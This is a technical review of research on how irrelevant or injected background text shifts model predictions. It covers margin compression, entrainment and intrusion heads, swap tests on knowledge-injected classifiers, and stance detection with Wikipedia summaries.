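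For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B, the slopes on four benchmarks were between 0.48 and 0.62, and the intercepts were between −1.61 and −0.92. $R^2$, the share of variation in the new margins that the line accounted for, was 0.74 to 0.90. The paper's main table labels these fits as the neutral condition, but the appendix shows that they come from the "possibly related" one. The fit was even better for InternVL3-8B but worse for Qwen2-VL-7B, which had an $R^2$ of only 0.42 on one benchmark.

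The slope is below 1 mainly because the margins became less spread out. Noise in the original margins can also flatten a fitted line, but on POPE, a benchmark about which objects are in an image, the two sets of LLaVA margins had a correlation of 0.95, so a slope of 0.55 means that the spread shrank by about 40%. In a version with a neutral introduction, the line needed both a slope and an intercept, which together gave an $R^2$ of 0.92 on held-out questions, compared with 0.76 for a constant shift and 0.64 for scaling alone.

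LLaVA's line on POPE had $a = 0.55$ and $b = -1.05$. The new margin is zero when

$$0.55\,m_0 - 1.05 = 0, \qquad m_0 = \frac{1.05}{0.55} \approx 1.91$$

The boundary between "yes" and "no" has moved from 0 to 1.91 on the scale of the original margins. A question now gets a "yes" only if its probability of "yes" was at least 87% before the sentence was added, so every original "no" stays a "no". An original margin of 1.5 becomes −0.23, so the probability of "yes" falls from 82% to 44% and the answer changes to "no". A margin of 3 becomes 0.6, so the probability falls from 95% to 65% and the answer is still "yes".

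The observed flips fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues divided the questions into three groups by the size of the original margin. Depending on the benchmark, 42% to 56% of LLaVA's answers flipped in the group with the smallest margins, compared with 0.1% to 10% in the group with the largest.

### How much of the shift is dilution

The straight line is well supported, but causes other than dilution could also produce it. Further tests with LLaVA on POPE varied what came with the question.

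| Added to the question | Slope $a$ | Intercept $b$ | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possibly related" introduction and sentence, after the question | 0.55 | −1.05 | 16.5% |
| The same introduction with no sentence | 0.58 | −0.91 | 13.5% |
| Neutral introduction and sentence, after the question | 0.71 | −1.24 | 14.5% |
| Neutral introduction with no sentence | 0.82 | −0.46 | 6.7% |
| "Possibly related" introduction and sentence, before the question | 0.73 | −0.04 | 3.7% |

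Most of the shift in the main experiment came from the introduction, which had almost the same effect with no caption after it. If dilution caused the shift, longer sentences should also lower the slope more, but the slope rose slightly, from 0.70 for short sentences to 0.74 for long ones, when they were placed before the question. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 tokens, so one sentence adds only a few percent to the input, and the slope would be above 0.9 if all tokens scored about the same. Dilution could still be responsible if the last few words scored very high in the heads that matter most, but nobody measured $\lambda$ in these models.

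The direction of the pull depends on the answer words, so irrelevant text doesn't always favour "no". When LLaVA had to answer "True" or "False" instead, the intercept was +1.12 and 87% of the answers were "True". The slope was again about 0.5, which seems to reflect a general weakening of the original evidence.

Even helpful text compressed the margins. A correct sentence about whether the object was present gave a slope of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for an irrelevant sentence and 0.37 for a false one. A low slope therefore shows that the added text affected the output, but it doesn't show that the text was irrelevant.

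### Why accuracy can hide the shift

A large margin can lose almost half its size without changing the label, so for many examples the only effect is lower confidence. Most of the labels that flip belong to examples near the boundary, where the model was often already wrong. Suppose a model gives its predicted label a 60% probability on 100 examples and is right on 60 of them. Flipping all 100 labels makes those 60 wrong and corrects the other 40. In a test set of 1,000, 10% of the labels have flipped, but accuracy has fallen by only 2 points.

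A shift toward "no" doesn't necessarily lower accuracy if enough of the right answers are "no", because the correct "no" answers gained can offset the correct "yes" answers lost. On MME, a benchmark with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, adding an irrelevant sentence with no introduction changed 9.0% of LLaVA's answers, but accuracy only went from 78.5% to 78.6%. Based on the reported recall, LLaVA lost about 94 correct "yes" answers and gained about 96 correct "no" answers across 2,374 questions. On AMBER, where two thirds of the right answers are "no", the same kind of addition raised InternVL3's accuracy by half a percentage point, although the share of "yes" questions it answered correctly fell by 4.7 percentage points.

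Flip rates depend on how one reads the model's answer. LLaVA's margin changed sign on 16.5% of POPE questions in the main condition, but the word the model generated changed on only 2.3%. A fine-tuned classifier with two labels avoids this ambiguity because the sign of its margin is its prediction.

Because the shift is systematic, it is partly reversible. Wang and colleagues fitted the line on some of the questions and applied its inverse, $(m_1 - b)/a$, to the rest. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE had fallen from 86.1% to 78.0%, and the correction raised it to 84.6%. Dividing by $a$ doesn't change the sign, so the correction affects the predicted label only by moving the threshold from 0 to $b$. The parameters fitted on POPE also raised accuracy on AMBER from 75.0% to 80.1%.

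### Contextual entrainment

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had five language models complete sentences, such as one that ends with a country's capital. They put a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word before each sentence. The words in the added text became more likely as the next word, even when they were random. Probabilities that had been between 0.001% and 0.1% rose by a factor of 10 to 100. This effect, which Niu and colleagues named *contextual entrainment*, was stronger when the added statement was false.

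These shifts also often leave the top answer unchanged. In questions about capitals, mentioning a wrong capital in the prompt raised its average rank from 1,757 to 38 in Llama-3.1-8B's list of likely next words, but the right capital stayed first. Switching off 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads moved the wrong capital back down to rank 1,290.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of these *entrainment heads* for each type of fact and concluded that the heads were specific to the task. Zheng and Shi (2026) revised that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, using 19 types of fact. They searched for one set of 80 heads across all the types together, and 75 of these also turned up in searches on single types. Switching off the shared set worked about as well on average as switching off a set chosen for one type, and did less damage to ordinary answers.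 Copying from the prompt therefore seems to rely largely on heads that are shared across types of fact.

A fine-tuned classifier is less prone to this kind of copying than a language model because it chooses between a few labels and has no output for "Tokyo" or "computers" that an added word could make more likely. Copying matters more for a prompted model that writes its label as a word, if the background contains that word. Copying may also extend to opinions. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that entrainment affects expressed opinions as well as factual answers. This resembles a stance classifier repeating the opinion in its background text.

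### The intrusion pathway

Copying raises the logit of "computers", which takes probability away from "Berlin" but can leave Berlin's own logit unchanged. Copying therefore doesn't explain why Niu and colleagues found a small drop in the right answer's logit in four of their five models when the added text was unrelated or random. Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in five language models, and called the route by which irrelevant text harms predictions the *intrusion pathway*.

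After an irrelevant sentence, the vector for the subject, "Germany", still carries the associations that were measured. The vectors for the irrelevant words also pick up associations, and some heads copy the identity of those words to the last position in the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word. Heads in the middle layers that attend to suitable types of answer put only about 1% of their attention on unrelated filler, compared with 19% to 27% on a correct answer stated in the added text. Support for the answer therefore weakens even though parts of the network distinguish relevant from irrelevant text.

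To find where it weakens, Kukreja and colleagues gave every head $h$ a score:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_h^{(n)} \cdot \max\left(0,\; D_h^{(n),\,\text{alone}} - D_h^{(n),\,\text{with}}\right)$$

$A_h$ is the share of the last position's attention in head $h$ that goes to the irrelevant text. $D_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the right answer, measured once without the irrelevant text and once with it. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to that logit when the text is present. Kukreja and colleagues call the top-scoring heads *intrusion heads*.

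They then split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. In most of the models, the irrelevant text supplied most of the added support for its own words, such as "Computers", but had almost no direct effect on the right answer, such as "Berlin". The right answer lost support because the question itself contributed less.

The attention figures suggest that dilution, which would produce this pattern, is only part of the cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, a set of 20 intrusion heads moved 9 percentage points of their attention to a short irrelevant sentence. Eight of those points came from the marker that opens the prompt, which contributed almost nothing to the answer either way. Dilution looks more plausible in GPT-2 XL, where the heads moved 25 points, including 9 from the words that state what is being asked for. Simple dilution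 would keep increasing the damage as more text was added, but the damage stopped growing at about 50 added tokens.

### Blocking the heads

Kukreja and colleagues next blocked attention from the last position to the added material in about ten intrusion heads per model, or 1% of the total. They did not mask heads that also help the model find answers in useful context. The softmax redistributes the blocked attention, so the question's contribution to each masked head's output grows by a factor of $1/(1 - A_h)$. In these heads, the mask therefore removes the irrelevant content and reverses the dilution.

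They tested the mask on two sets of arithmetic problems with irrelevant statements, on questions with extra Wikipedia paragraphs, and on medical questions with extra abstracts. On average, the mask recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractors. Blocking 20 heads, including some that attend to useful context, recovered only 31%.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With eight extra Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four extra paragraphs, accuracy fell to 44%, and the mask made no difference. In Pythia-6.9B, one extra medical abstract happened to raise accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask lowered it to 57%.

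It is also unclear whether the mask works the way the analysis describes. On the factual questions used to select the heads, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by about 1.45, and blocking ten heads restored only 0.009 of that. The much larger gains on longer tasks may come from something else these heads do when a model writes several words in a row.

A second intervention replaced the last position's entire vector with the one from a run without the distractors, repeating this for every word the model generated. It recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. This is an *oracle* test, because it requires knowing in advance what the model would compute from the clean input. The replacement took place at layer 30 of 32 in three of the models and at layer 26 of 28 in the fourth. By then the vector is close to being the finished prediction, so one would expect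 nearly full recovery wherever the damage began, which makes this result weaker evidence about the mechanism than the 57% figure.

Kukreja and colleagues distinguish intrusion heads from the entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found. None of the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. Two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence that the sets are separate. The sets differ more clearly in position, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

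### Length without distraction

Adding irrelevant text also makes the input longer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the effects of length and irrelevance by putting filler between the facts needed to solve a problem and the question about them. The filler was first essays, then whitespace, and finally tokens that a mask hid entirely from attention.

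Performance generally improved when whitespace replaced the essays, so distraction caused some of the loss. But with 30,000 whitespace tokens, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7 points on every task. Accuracy also fell when the filler was hidden from the model's attention. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy was 62.8% without filler, 11.3 points lower with 3,750 hidden tokens and 21.1 points lower with 30,000. Hidden tokens can't draw attention away from the text or pass on content. The remaining difference is the greater distance between the facts and the question, which Du and colleagues connect to the distances the models had mostly seen in training.

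The distance between the facts and the question can't be the whole explanation. Llama still lost up to 20 points when the whitespace came before both of them, which kept them adjacent. But the whitespace was visible to the model in that test, so dilution could have contributed.

The length effect is probably small for a classifier given a few sentences of background. The shortest filler in the masked test was seven times BERT's length limit, and knowledge placed after the text doesn't change the text's position numbers. The effect could matter more for ModernBERT, which accepts longer inputs, particularly if the knowledge comes before the text.

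### Lost answers in small language models

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) found harm at much shorter lengths, in tests of models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. For four of the models, Pandey identified the questions each one answered correctly by itself, then asked them again with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. All four models then got some of these questions wrong, even when one of the passages contained the answer.

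| Model | Lost with retrieved passages | Lost with the answer in a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% | 41.6% |

The smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, lost all of its correct answers, but it had only 11. In the 1.5B and 3B models, the difference between ordinary passages and passages containing the answer was not statistically significant. Pandey took this as a sign that the presence of a passage caused the harm, whatever its content.

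These percentages overstate the damage. They cover only questions each model had already answered correctly, so each model starts at 100% and any change to the prompt can only lower its score. Rewording the prompt without adding a passage would probably have lost some answers too. The samples were also small, because the models (excluding SmolLM2) had answered only 9% to 19% of the questions correctly. Over all questions, adding retrieved passages lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 points, and the 7B model gained about 4 points when a passage contained the answer. Scoring also required an exact match, so a full sentence containing the right answer counted as wrong. The models were compressed to 4 bits per weight, though an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B also fell from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5% when passages were added.

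Pandey suggests three possible causes: attention dilution, a conflict with the instruction to answer from the passage, and a preference for early tokens. The 3B model scored 12.0% when told to use the passages, 12.5% when told that it could ignore them, and 19.5% without any passages. Because the more permissive instruction barely helped, the conflict is unlikely to be the main cause, but the experiments don't separate the other two.

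### Testing this on a fine-tuned classifier

The models in these experiments were general language models and multimodal models that first received the irrelevant material at prediction time. None was fine-tuned as a classifier with the added text in its input. The closest match is therefore a classifier trained on plain text and given knowledge only at prediction time. Training with the knowledge present could teach a network to give it low attention scores or to cancel a constant pull, though it can also have harmful effects. BERT also attends in both directions, so the representations of text tokens can change in response to knowledge that comes after them. In the decoder-only language models that Kukreja and colleagues studied, tokens cannot attend to later ones.

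An experiment needing fairly little compute would show whether the straight line also holds for an encoder such as BERT, fine-tuned on the text alone. One could record the margin for each held-out example without an irrelevant sentence ($m_0$) and with one ($m_1$), fit $m_1 = a\,m_0 + b$ on half of these examples, and check on the other half whether the predictions that flip are those with $m_0$ between 0 and $-b/a$. Repeating this with several training seeds would show how stable $a$ and $b$ are.

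Three controls would help identify the cause. Adding only the separator token measures the effect of the format, which accounted for most of the effect in LLaVA. Adding the sentence but hiding it from attention measures the effect of length. Varying the sentence's length while recording the classification token's attention tests for dilution. If dilution is the cause, the slope should fall as the share of attention left to the text falls. If the share falls but the slope doesn't, something other than dilution is compressing the margins.

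The same measurements on an encoder fine-tuned with knowledge would show what it had learned to ignore. Such an encoder may never have received text without knowledge, so the baseline should be the text with one irrelevant sentence, and the comparison should be the same text with a different one. If the encoder has learned to ignore irrelevant sentences, swapping them should barely change its margins, and a line fitted to the two sets of margins should have a slope near 1, an intercept near 0 and little scatter around it.

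## What a classifier learns when it is trained with useless knowledge

A classifier trained with irrelevant knowledge in its input can learn to ignore it, but chance correlations between useless features and labels make this harder when there are few training examples.

### The cost of irrelevant features

Suppose a training set contains 20 messages, and the background for each one supplies 1,000 yes-or-no features that are unrelated to sarcasm and as random as coin tosses. Each feature has a 2.1% chance of agreeing with the label on at least 15 of the 20 messages, so about 21 of the 1,000 will look like good evidence of sarcasm. Another 21 or so will disagree with the label on at least 15 messages, and the classifier can use those too, by giving them negative weights. With 100 messages, the chance that a feature agrees on at least 75 is about 3 in 10 million, so almost certainly none of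 the 1,000 will.

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) analyses how many more examples a learner needs as irrelevant features accumulate. The paper is mainly about logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights to make the model less likely to fit coincidences. *L1 regularisation* penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to make many weights exactly zero. *L2 regularisation* penalises the sum of their squares, which makes weights smaller but rarely zero.

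Let $n$ be the number of features, of which only a few matter, and $m$ the number of training examples. Ng proved that with L1 regularisation it is enough for $m$ to grow in proportion to $\log n$. With L2 regularisation, there are problems on which reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ requires

$$m \geq c\,\frac{n}{\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $c$. One such problem is very simple: the label depends only on whether a single feature exceeds a threshold.

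The lower bound holds for every *rotationally invariant* learner, meaning one whose predictions stay the same if we rotate all the training and test inputs the same way. A rotation spreads the information in one feature over many. A learner that does equally well before and after the rotation isn't biased toward explanations that use a single feature, so it has to search all directions in $n$-dimensional space.

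Suppose both learners need 50 examples when there are 100 features. With 10,000 features, logarithmic growth raises the requirement to 100 examples and linear growth raises it to 5,000. In Ng's experiment, with 100 examples and one relevant feature, the error under L2 regularisation rose quickly towards 50% as the number of features increased to 1,000, while the error under L1 regularisation stayed low.

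Ng counts neural networks trained by backpropagation as rotationally invariant if their starting weights are drawn from a distribution that favours no direction. Pretrained weights don't meet this condition, because pre-training has made BERT more sensitive to some directions than to others. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to fine-tuning BERT, but neither does the guarantee for L1 regularisation, so the theorems don't establish how fast the number of training examples needed grows with the number of irrelevant features. It is also unclear what to count as a feature. Sixty tokens of background add 46,080 numbers to the input of BERT's first layer, but these are far from independent, since the choice of words determines all of them.

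Ng's remark about support vector machines, another kind of classifier, may apply better to BERT. Irrelevant features hurt support vector machines by spreading the data out relative to the gap between the classes. By the same reasoning, background that barely changes BERT's pooled vector should do little harm, however long it is.

### The first swap tests

A *swap test* replaces an example's knowledge with random or mismatched knowledge to see whether the content matters. Fu, Zhang and colleagues introduced the test in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) to find out whether the gains reported for knowledge-injected models came from the knowledge. They fine-tuned each system with *aligned* knowledge, which a program had matched to the text, and again with entries drawn at random from the same source. For three systems, they also tried random numbers (Gaussian noise).

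The systems were K-BERT, ERNIE, LUKE, KnowBert and KeBioLM. The last three, like ERNIE, add vectors for entities, and KeBioLM specialises in biomedical text. The 12 datasets covered finding names in text, classifying entities and the relations between them, answering questions, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Each result is an average over five seeds. The F1 scores for the three systems tested with noise include these:

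| System and task | Aligned | Random | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms in patient records | 94.00 ± 0.18 | 93.89 ± 0.33 | 93.79 ± 0.32 |
| ERNIE, types of entity (Open Entity) | 75.33 ± 0.41 | 75.37 ± 0.31 | 75.07 ± 0.06 |
| LUKE, reading comprehension (SQuAD 1.1) | 92.34 ± 0.09 | 92.39 ± 0.11 | 92.33 ± 0.04 |

(Where Fu and colleagues compare random knowledge with noise, their "random" rows for ERNIE and LUKE repeat the aligned scores. The random scores above come from their main comparison.)

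Excluding the FewRel dataset, the paper compares aligned and random knowledge 14 times. Models scored higher with aligned knowledge in six comparisons, lower in seven and the same in one, and the largest difference was 0.74 points. Some of these comparisons are much more informative than others. LUKE's scores barely varied between seeds, so even a small benefit would have been visible. ERNIE's scores on TACRED, where the task is to name the relation between two entities, had a spread of 3.6 points, so a real difference of three or four points could have gone unnoticed.

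Each condition in these tests had its own trained model, so the comparison estimates whether the content is useful. Measuring how much a model relies on the knowledge requires keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the knowledge it receives at prediction time.

Fu and colleagues also switched ERNIE from aligned to random entities. The classification token's vector barely changed, with a cosine similarity generally above 98%. Similar vectors can still lead to different labels, so they compared the predictions too, and more than 99.6% were identical on TACRED. ERNIE had learned to make almost no use of the entity vectors on this task.

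On FewRel, by contrast, ERNIE scored 87.9 with aligned entities and 85.6 with random ones. Fu and colleagues distrust this result because FewRel's labels are Wikidata relations, and the difference between two of ERNIE's entity vectors may reveal the relation. ERNIE's developers had removed FewRel's facts from the graph, but the vectors could still indicate that one name is a person and the other a city, which narrows down the possible relations. Whether or not this counts as a leak, the result shows that the same architecture can use injected vectors when they are relevant to the label.

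### Why random knowledge did no worse

One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to ignore knowledge that doesn't help. ERNIE's stable predictions on TACRED support this explanation, as does recent work on language models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered scores on factual questions by 30–40%, and that training on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the drop to 10%.

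Training a model with irrelevant text doesn't always remove the harm that such text causes. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the training examples included up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant material, such as passages of Shakespeare. The model became more robust, but irrelevant text still lowered its performance on maths problems. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions that contained irrelevant information but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

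Fu and colleagues favour a different explanation for why even random knowledge seemed to beat plain BERT. It may act as regularisation by making the training examples harder to memorise. Aligned knowledge, random knowledge and noise all narrowed the gap between ERNIE's training loss and its held-out loss on Open Entity. But the gap could have narrowed simply because the model fitted the training data less well, without doing any better on new examples.

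The apparent gains over BERT are also weak evidence for regularisation, because the baselines are different models. ERNIE had extra pre-training with entities, and LUKE builds on RoBERTa but is compared with BERT-large. A fairer baseline is ERNIE fine-tuned without entity vectors, which scored an F1 of 85.8 on FewRel. Random vectors did no better, at 85.6. INJECT's small gain with random text may have come from its second encoder.

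Many of the tasks may also not have needed the knowledge, either because the text was sufficient or because pre-training had already supplied the relevant facts. The FewRel result fits this explanation, since the content mattered on a task where it was closely related to the labels. In a more recent example, *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) reports that a public medical knowledge graph produced no significant improvement on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for either weak or strong language models. The margins of error were 4 to 7 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

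These explanations are compatible, since a model could learn to ignore its knowledge because the text was enough. Fine-tuning the same network with aligned knowledge, random knowledge and a vector that is the same for every example would separate them. If the network scored higher on held-out data with random knowledge than with the constant vector, that would be evidence of regularisation. If it scored the same with all three, the content of the knowledge would be useless for that network on that task.

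### Noise in sentiment classification

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2022) tested and rejected the regularisation idea in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Network Towards Multiview Representation Learning for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*. Their classifier, KGAN, classifies a sentence as positive, negative or neutral about a particular thing, such as a restaurant's service. One of its three branches looks up each word in a table of vectors trained on a knowledge graph, and the other two process the wording and grammar.

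Zhong and colleagues replaced between 1% and 20% of the knowledge vectors with random ones and measured performance on laptop reviews. The BERT version of KGAN tolerated up to about 5% noise, but its performance fell at 20%. They concluded that KGAN benefits from the content of the knowledge, and that noisy knowledge doesn't act as regularisation.

The result is good evidence that the content mattered, but weaker evidence against regularisation. Each random vector replaced a real one, so the loss of real knowledge could have outweighed a small regularising benefit. The test set also has only 639 examples, so a one-point drop in accuracy is about six examples. The knowledge doesn't seem to contribute much either. On restaurant reviews, a version of KGAN that combines its branches in a simple way scored 83.46% with the knowledge branch and 82.81% without it.

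KGAN may still depend on its knowledge more than ERNIE does. It looks up a vector for every word it can, including words that express opinions, and passes the result to the final classifier through a separate branch. ERNIE adds vectors only to entity names.

### A smaller knowledge graph

Fu and colleagues concluded that the models failed to extract anything from the knowledge because there was too much of it and it was too complicated. In a further experiment, they appended Wikidata triples to the text they gave plain BERT. As they added more triples, the advantage of real triples over random ones generally shrank.

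Their remedy was a pruned concept graph, which replaces detailed facts with a name, its type and a broader concept from WordNet, a dictionary of about 117,000 concepts. For example, a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat gets the addition "Grumpy Cat cat animal". On FewRel, BERT's F1 was 87.3 with the right concepts and 83.4 with random ones, a difference of 3.9 points. The difference for ERNIE was 2.2 points.

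The gap grew because random concepts did more damage as text than random entities had done as vectors, which fits the earlier evidence that concatenation exposes a classifier to irrelevant material. The wider gap doesn't mean that the pruned knowledge was more helpful, since ERNIE had scored slightly higher, at 87.9, with its aligned vectors. The right concepts raised BERT's score 2.4 points above its published score without knowledge, so they were probably useful for this task. But the remedy changed both the knowledge and how it entered the network, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from pruning.

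The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On Open Entity, the right concepts scored 0.4 points higher than random ones. On TACRED they scored 5.5 points higher, but the runs with random concepts had a spread of 8.8 points, and BERT without any knowledge scored only half a point below the right concepts. Fu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 50 examples from TACRED. It got 44 right with no added triples, 44 with Wikidata triples and 46 with concepts.

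### Knowledge graphs stripped of their meaning

Three years earlier, in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) had applied a similar idea to already-trained models. They trained question-answering systems with ConceptNet, froze the weights, and then altered every edge in the graph. These systems choose among several answers by combining BERT's encoding of the question with a vector computed from the relevant part of the graph.

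Some alterations were simple, such as swapping relations between edges or deleting all but ten edges. In another, a program learned by trial and error which relations to substitute to make the facts as implausible as possible while keeping the system's answers correct. The accuracies below are for a system called MHGRN.

| Graph at prediction time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (BERT trained without a graph) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
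| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by the learned program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Zeros in place of the graph's vector | 54.0% | 66.4% |

On OpenBookQA, the system scored 4.4 points higher than BERT trained without a graph, even when zeros replaced the graph's vector. Most of the six-point gain must therefore have come from differences in training rather than from facts the system consulted when it answered, which a comparison of only the first two rows would not show. Training with a graph may have regularised the text encoder, the extra parameters may have helped, or the run without a graph may have been unlucky.

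The result was different on CommonsenseQA, whose questions were written from ConceptNet's own facts. The simple alterations removed the whole gain, while the learned substitutions preserved a little over half of it. The graph with learned substitutions wasn't necessarily irrelevant, however. The program that made them was rewarded for keeping the answers right, so it could preserve patterns the model was able to use, even if a person would find the altered facts absurd.

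Raman and colleagues found that systems that recommend music and films were even less sensitive to meaning. Swapping relations did not change accuracy, although deleting nearly all the edges removed the benefit of the graph. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, later tested more recommenders and also found that removing or randomly distorting the knowledge does not necessarily lower accuracy.

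These results make it risky to explain a prediction by the facts that received the most attention. MHGRN can display the path through the graph that it weighted most heavily. For one question about something more personal than printed cards, that path linked "print" to "handwritten" as its antonym, which looks like a sensible reason. After the alterations, the corresponding path linked the same two words with the relation "does not desire".

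Three people rated such paths for 30 correctly answered questions from each dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for relevance to the question was 0.08 with CommonsenseQA's original graph and 0.12 with the altered one. On OpenBookQA the ratings were 0.11 and 0.10. The raters agreed only slightly, so the small differences between the graphs mean little. But even the original graph's paths were rarely relevant. A plausible path with a high attention weight isn't enough to show that the model used the fact the way a person would.

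### Tests on newer models

More recent studies have repeated parts of these experiments with language models that receive a graph as text or as special tokens. In *When Structure Doesn't Help*, Xu, You and Ma (2025) report the clearest case of harm despite training. They trained systems built on the language model Vicuna-7B to classify items in networks, such as papers linked by citations. Accuracy averaged 75.3% over six datasets when the systems received only each item's own text, and 69.5% when they also received its neighbours in a structured order.

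Accuracy fell mainly where linked items tend to have different labels. On School, a collection of web pages, it fell from 91.1% to 66.4%. On Cora, where papers mostly cite others on the same topic, it rose from 85.4% to 88.1%. The system could have matched its text-only accuracy on School by ignoring the neighbours, but it didn't learn to do so.

Another result resembles the problem with attention paths. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the graph tokens with the largest activations in two such systems. In LLaGA, one of the two, the two most active tokens were always padding, which contains no information about the graph. Removing them left accuracy on a citation dataset at 77.0%, while removing two other tokens at random lowered it to 74.4%.

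Swap tests on newer models give different results for different datasets, and for different models given the same knowledge. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, asked LLaMA-3-8B for the number of steps between two points in a graph and compared readable, shuffled and missing graph tokens. Shuffling the tokens hurt performance on some datasets but made little difference on others. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026), where models generated scientific hypotheses, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.29 higher on one measure with a real knowledge graph than with a random one. For Mistral-7B, the difference was 0.008, which was not significant, and shuffling the real graph's structure raised the model's score by 0.09.

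## Stance and hate speech detection: when background text helped and when it hurt

People often take a side without explaining what they are talking about, so background text should help with stance detection. *Infusing Knowledge from Wikipedia to Enhance Stance Detection* (He, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2022) gives the example "All Republican presidents are better!" This supports Donald Trump, but only a reader who knows that he was a Republican president can tell. The paper's classifier, WS-BERT, therefore receives a summary of the target's Wikipedia page along with each text.

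### One Wikipedia summary per target

WS-BERT has two versions. WS-BERT-Single, for formal writing, concatenates the text, target and summary into one sequence and encodes it with a single BERT. WS-BERT-Dual, for tweets, encodes the tweet and target with a model pre-trained on tweets, and the summary with an ordinary BERT. It then concatenates the two pooled vectors, and a single layer turns the result into logits.

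He et al. compared each version with the same text encoder without the Wikipedia text. P-Stance contains tweets about three American politicians, COVID-19-Stance contains tweets about four pandemic topics, and VAST contains reader comments on about 6,000 targets. The scores are macro-F1.

| Dataset and test | Version | No background | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Stance, same target in training and test | Dual | 82.1 | 82.8 |
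| COVID-19-Stance, same target in training and test | Dual | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| P-Stance, different target in test | Dual | 62.5 | 68.3 |
| VAST, targets new or rare in training | Single | 70.0 | 74.5 |

Every tweet about a target comes with the same summary, so the summary alone can't separate supporters from opponents. It can help with individual tweets only by changing how the classifier reads them. WS-BERT-Dual, as described, can't do this, because its logits are a sum:

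$$z = W_1 h_{\text{tweet}} + W_2 h_{\text{summary}} + b$$

For a given target, $W_2 h_{\text{summary}}$ is the same for every tweet at prediction time. It moves the threshold between the labels, which the constant $b$ can already do in a classifier without Wikipedia. The gains of 0.7 and 1.4 points in the first two rows therefore can't come from using facts in the summary to interpret the tweets. The second encoder may have affected training, or the gains may be due to chance. The paper doesn't report the spread across seeds, and its own runs of the two baselines scored 1.6 and 3.6 points higher than the published versions.

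The same reasoning applies to the third row. A model trained on tweets about Trump had seen only Trump's summary, so it could not learn what a different summary implies. Yet macro-F1 on tweets about Biden rose from 52.2 to 68.3. A shifted threshold seems a likelier explanation than facts about Biden, because moving the threshold can have a large effect when a classifier gives a new target too many of one label. The gain is also measured from the rerun's baseline of 52.2, well below the published baseline of 58.9.

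VAST provides the best evidence for WS-BERT, with gains of 5.2 points on targets absent from training and 3.6 on rare ones. The single encoder lets the words of the comment and the summary attend to each other, and training on thousands of targets gives it a chance to learn how to use a summary. Some targets, such as "b-12" (the vitamin), are also obscure without one. The experiment had no control with mismatched summaries, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the summaries' content.

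### Background chosen for each tweet

Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Stance Detection on Social Media with Background Knowledge*, selected background text separately for each tweet. Their framework, KASD, collects ten Wikipedia pages per target and splits them into sections of about 400 words. It retrieves sections that share important words with the tweet or with the topics common in tweets about that target. ChatGPT then discards irrelevant sections and summarises what is relevant in the others. Separately, ChatGPT rewrites the tweet to spell out slang, abbreviations and hashtags.

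KASD feeds the result to a fine-tuned RoBERTa or to ChatGPT itself. The macro-F1 scores below are for targets seen in training (P-Stance) and new targets (VAST).

| Classifier and dataset | Neither | Wikipedia only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, P-Stance | 82.2 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| RoBERTa, VAST | 73.2 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| ChatGPT, P-Stance | 83.1 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 83.2 |
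| ChatGPT, VAST | 62.3 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 67.0 |

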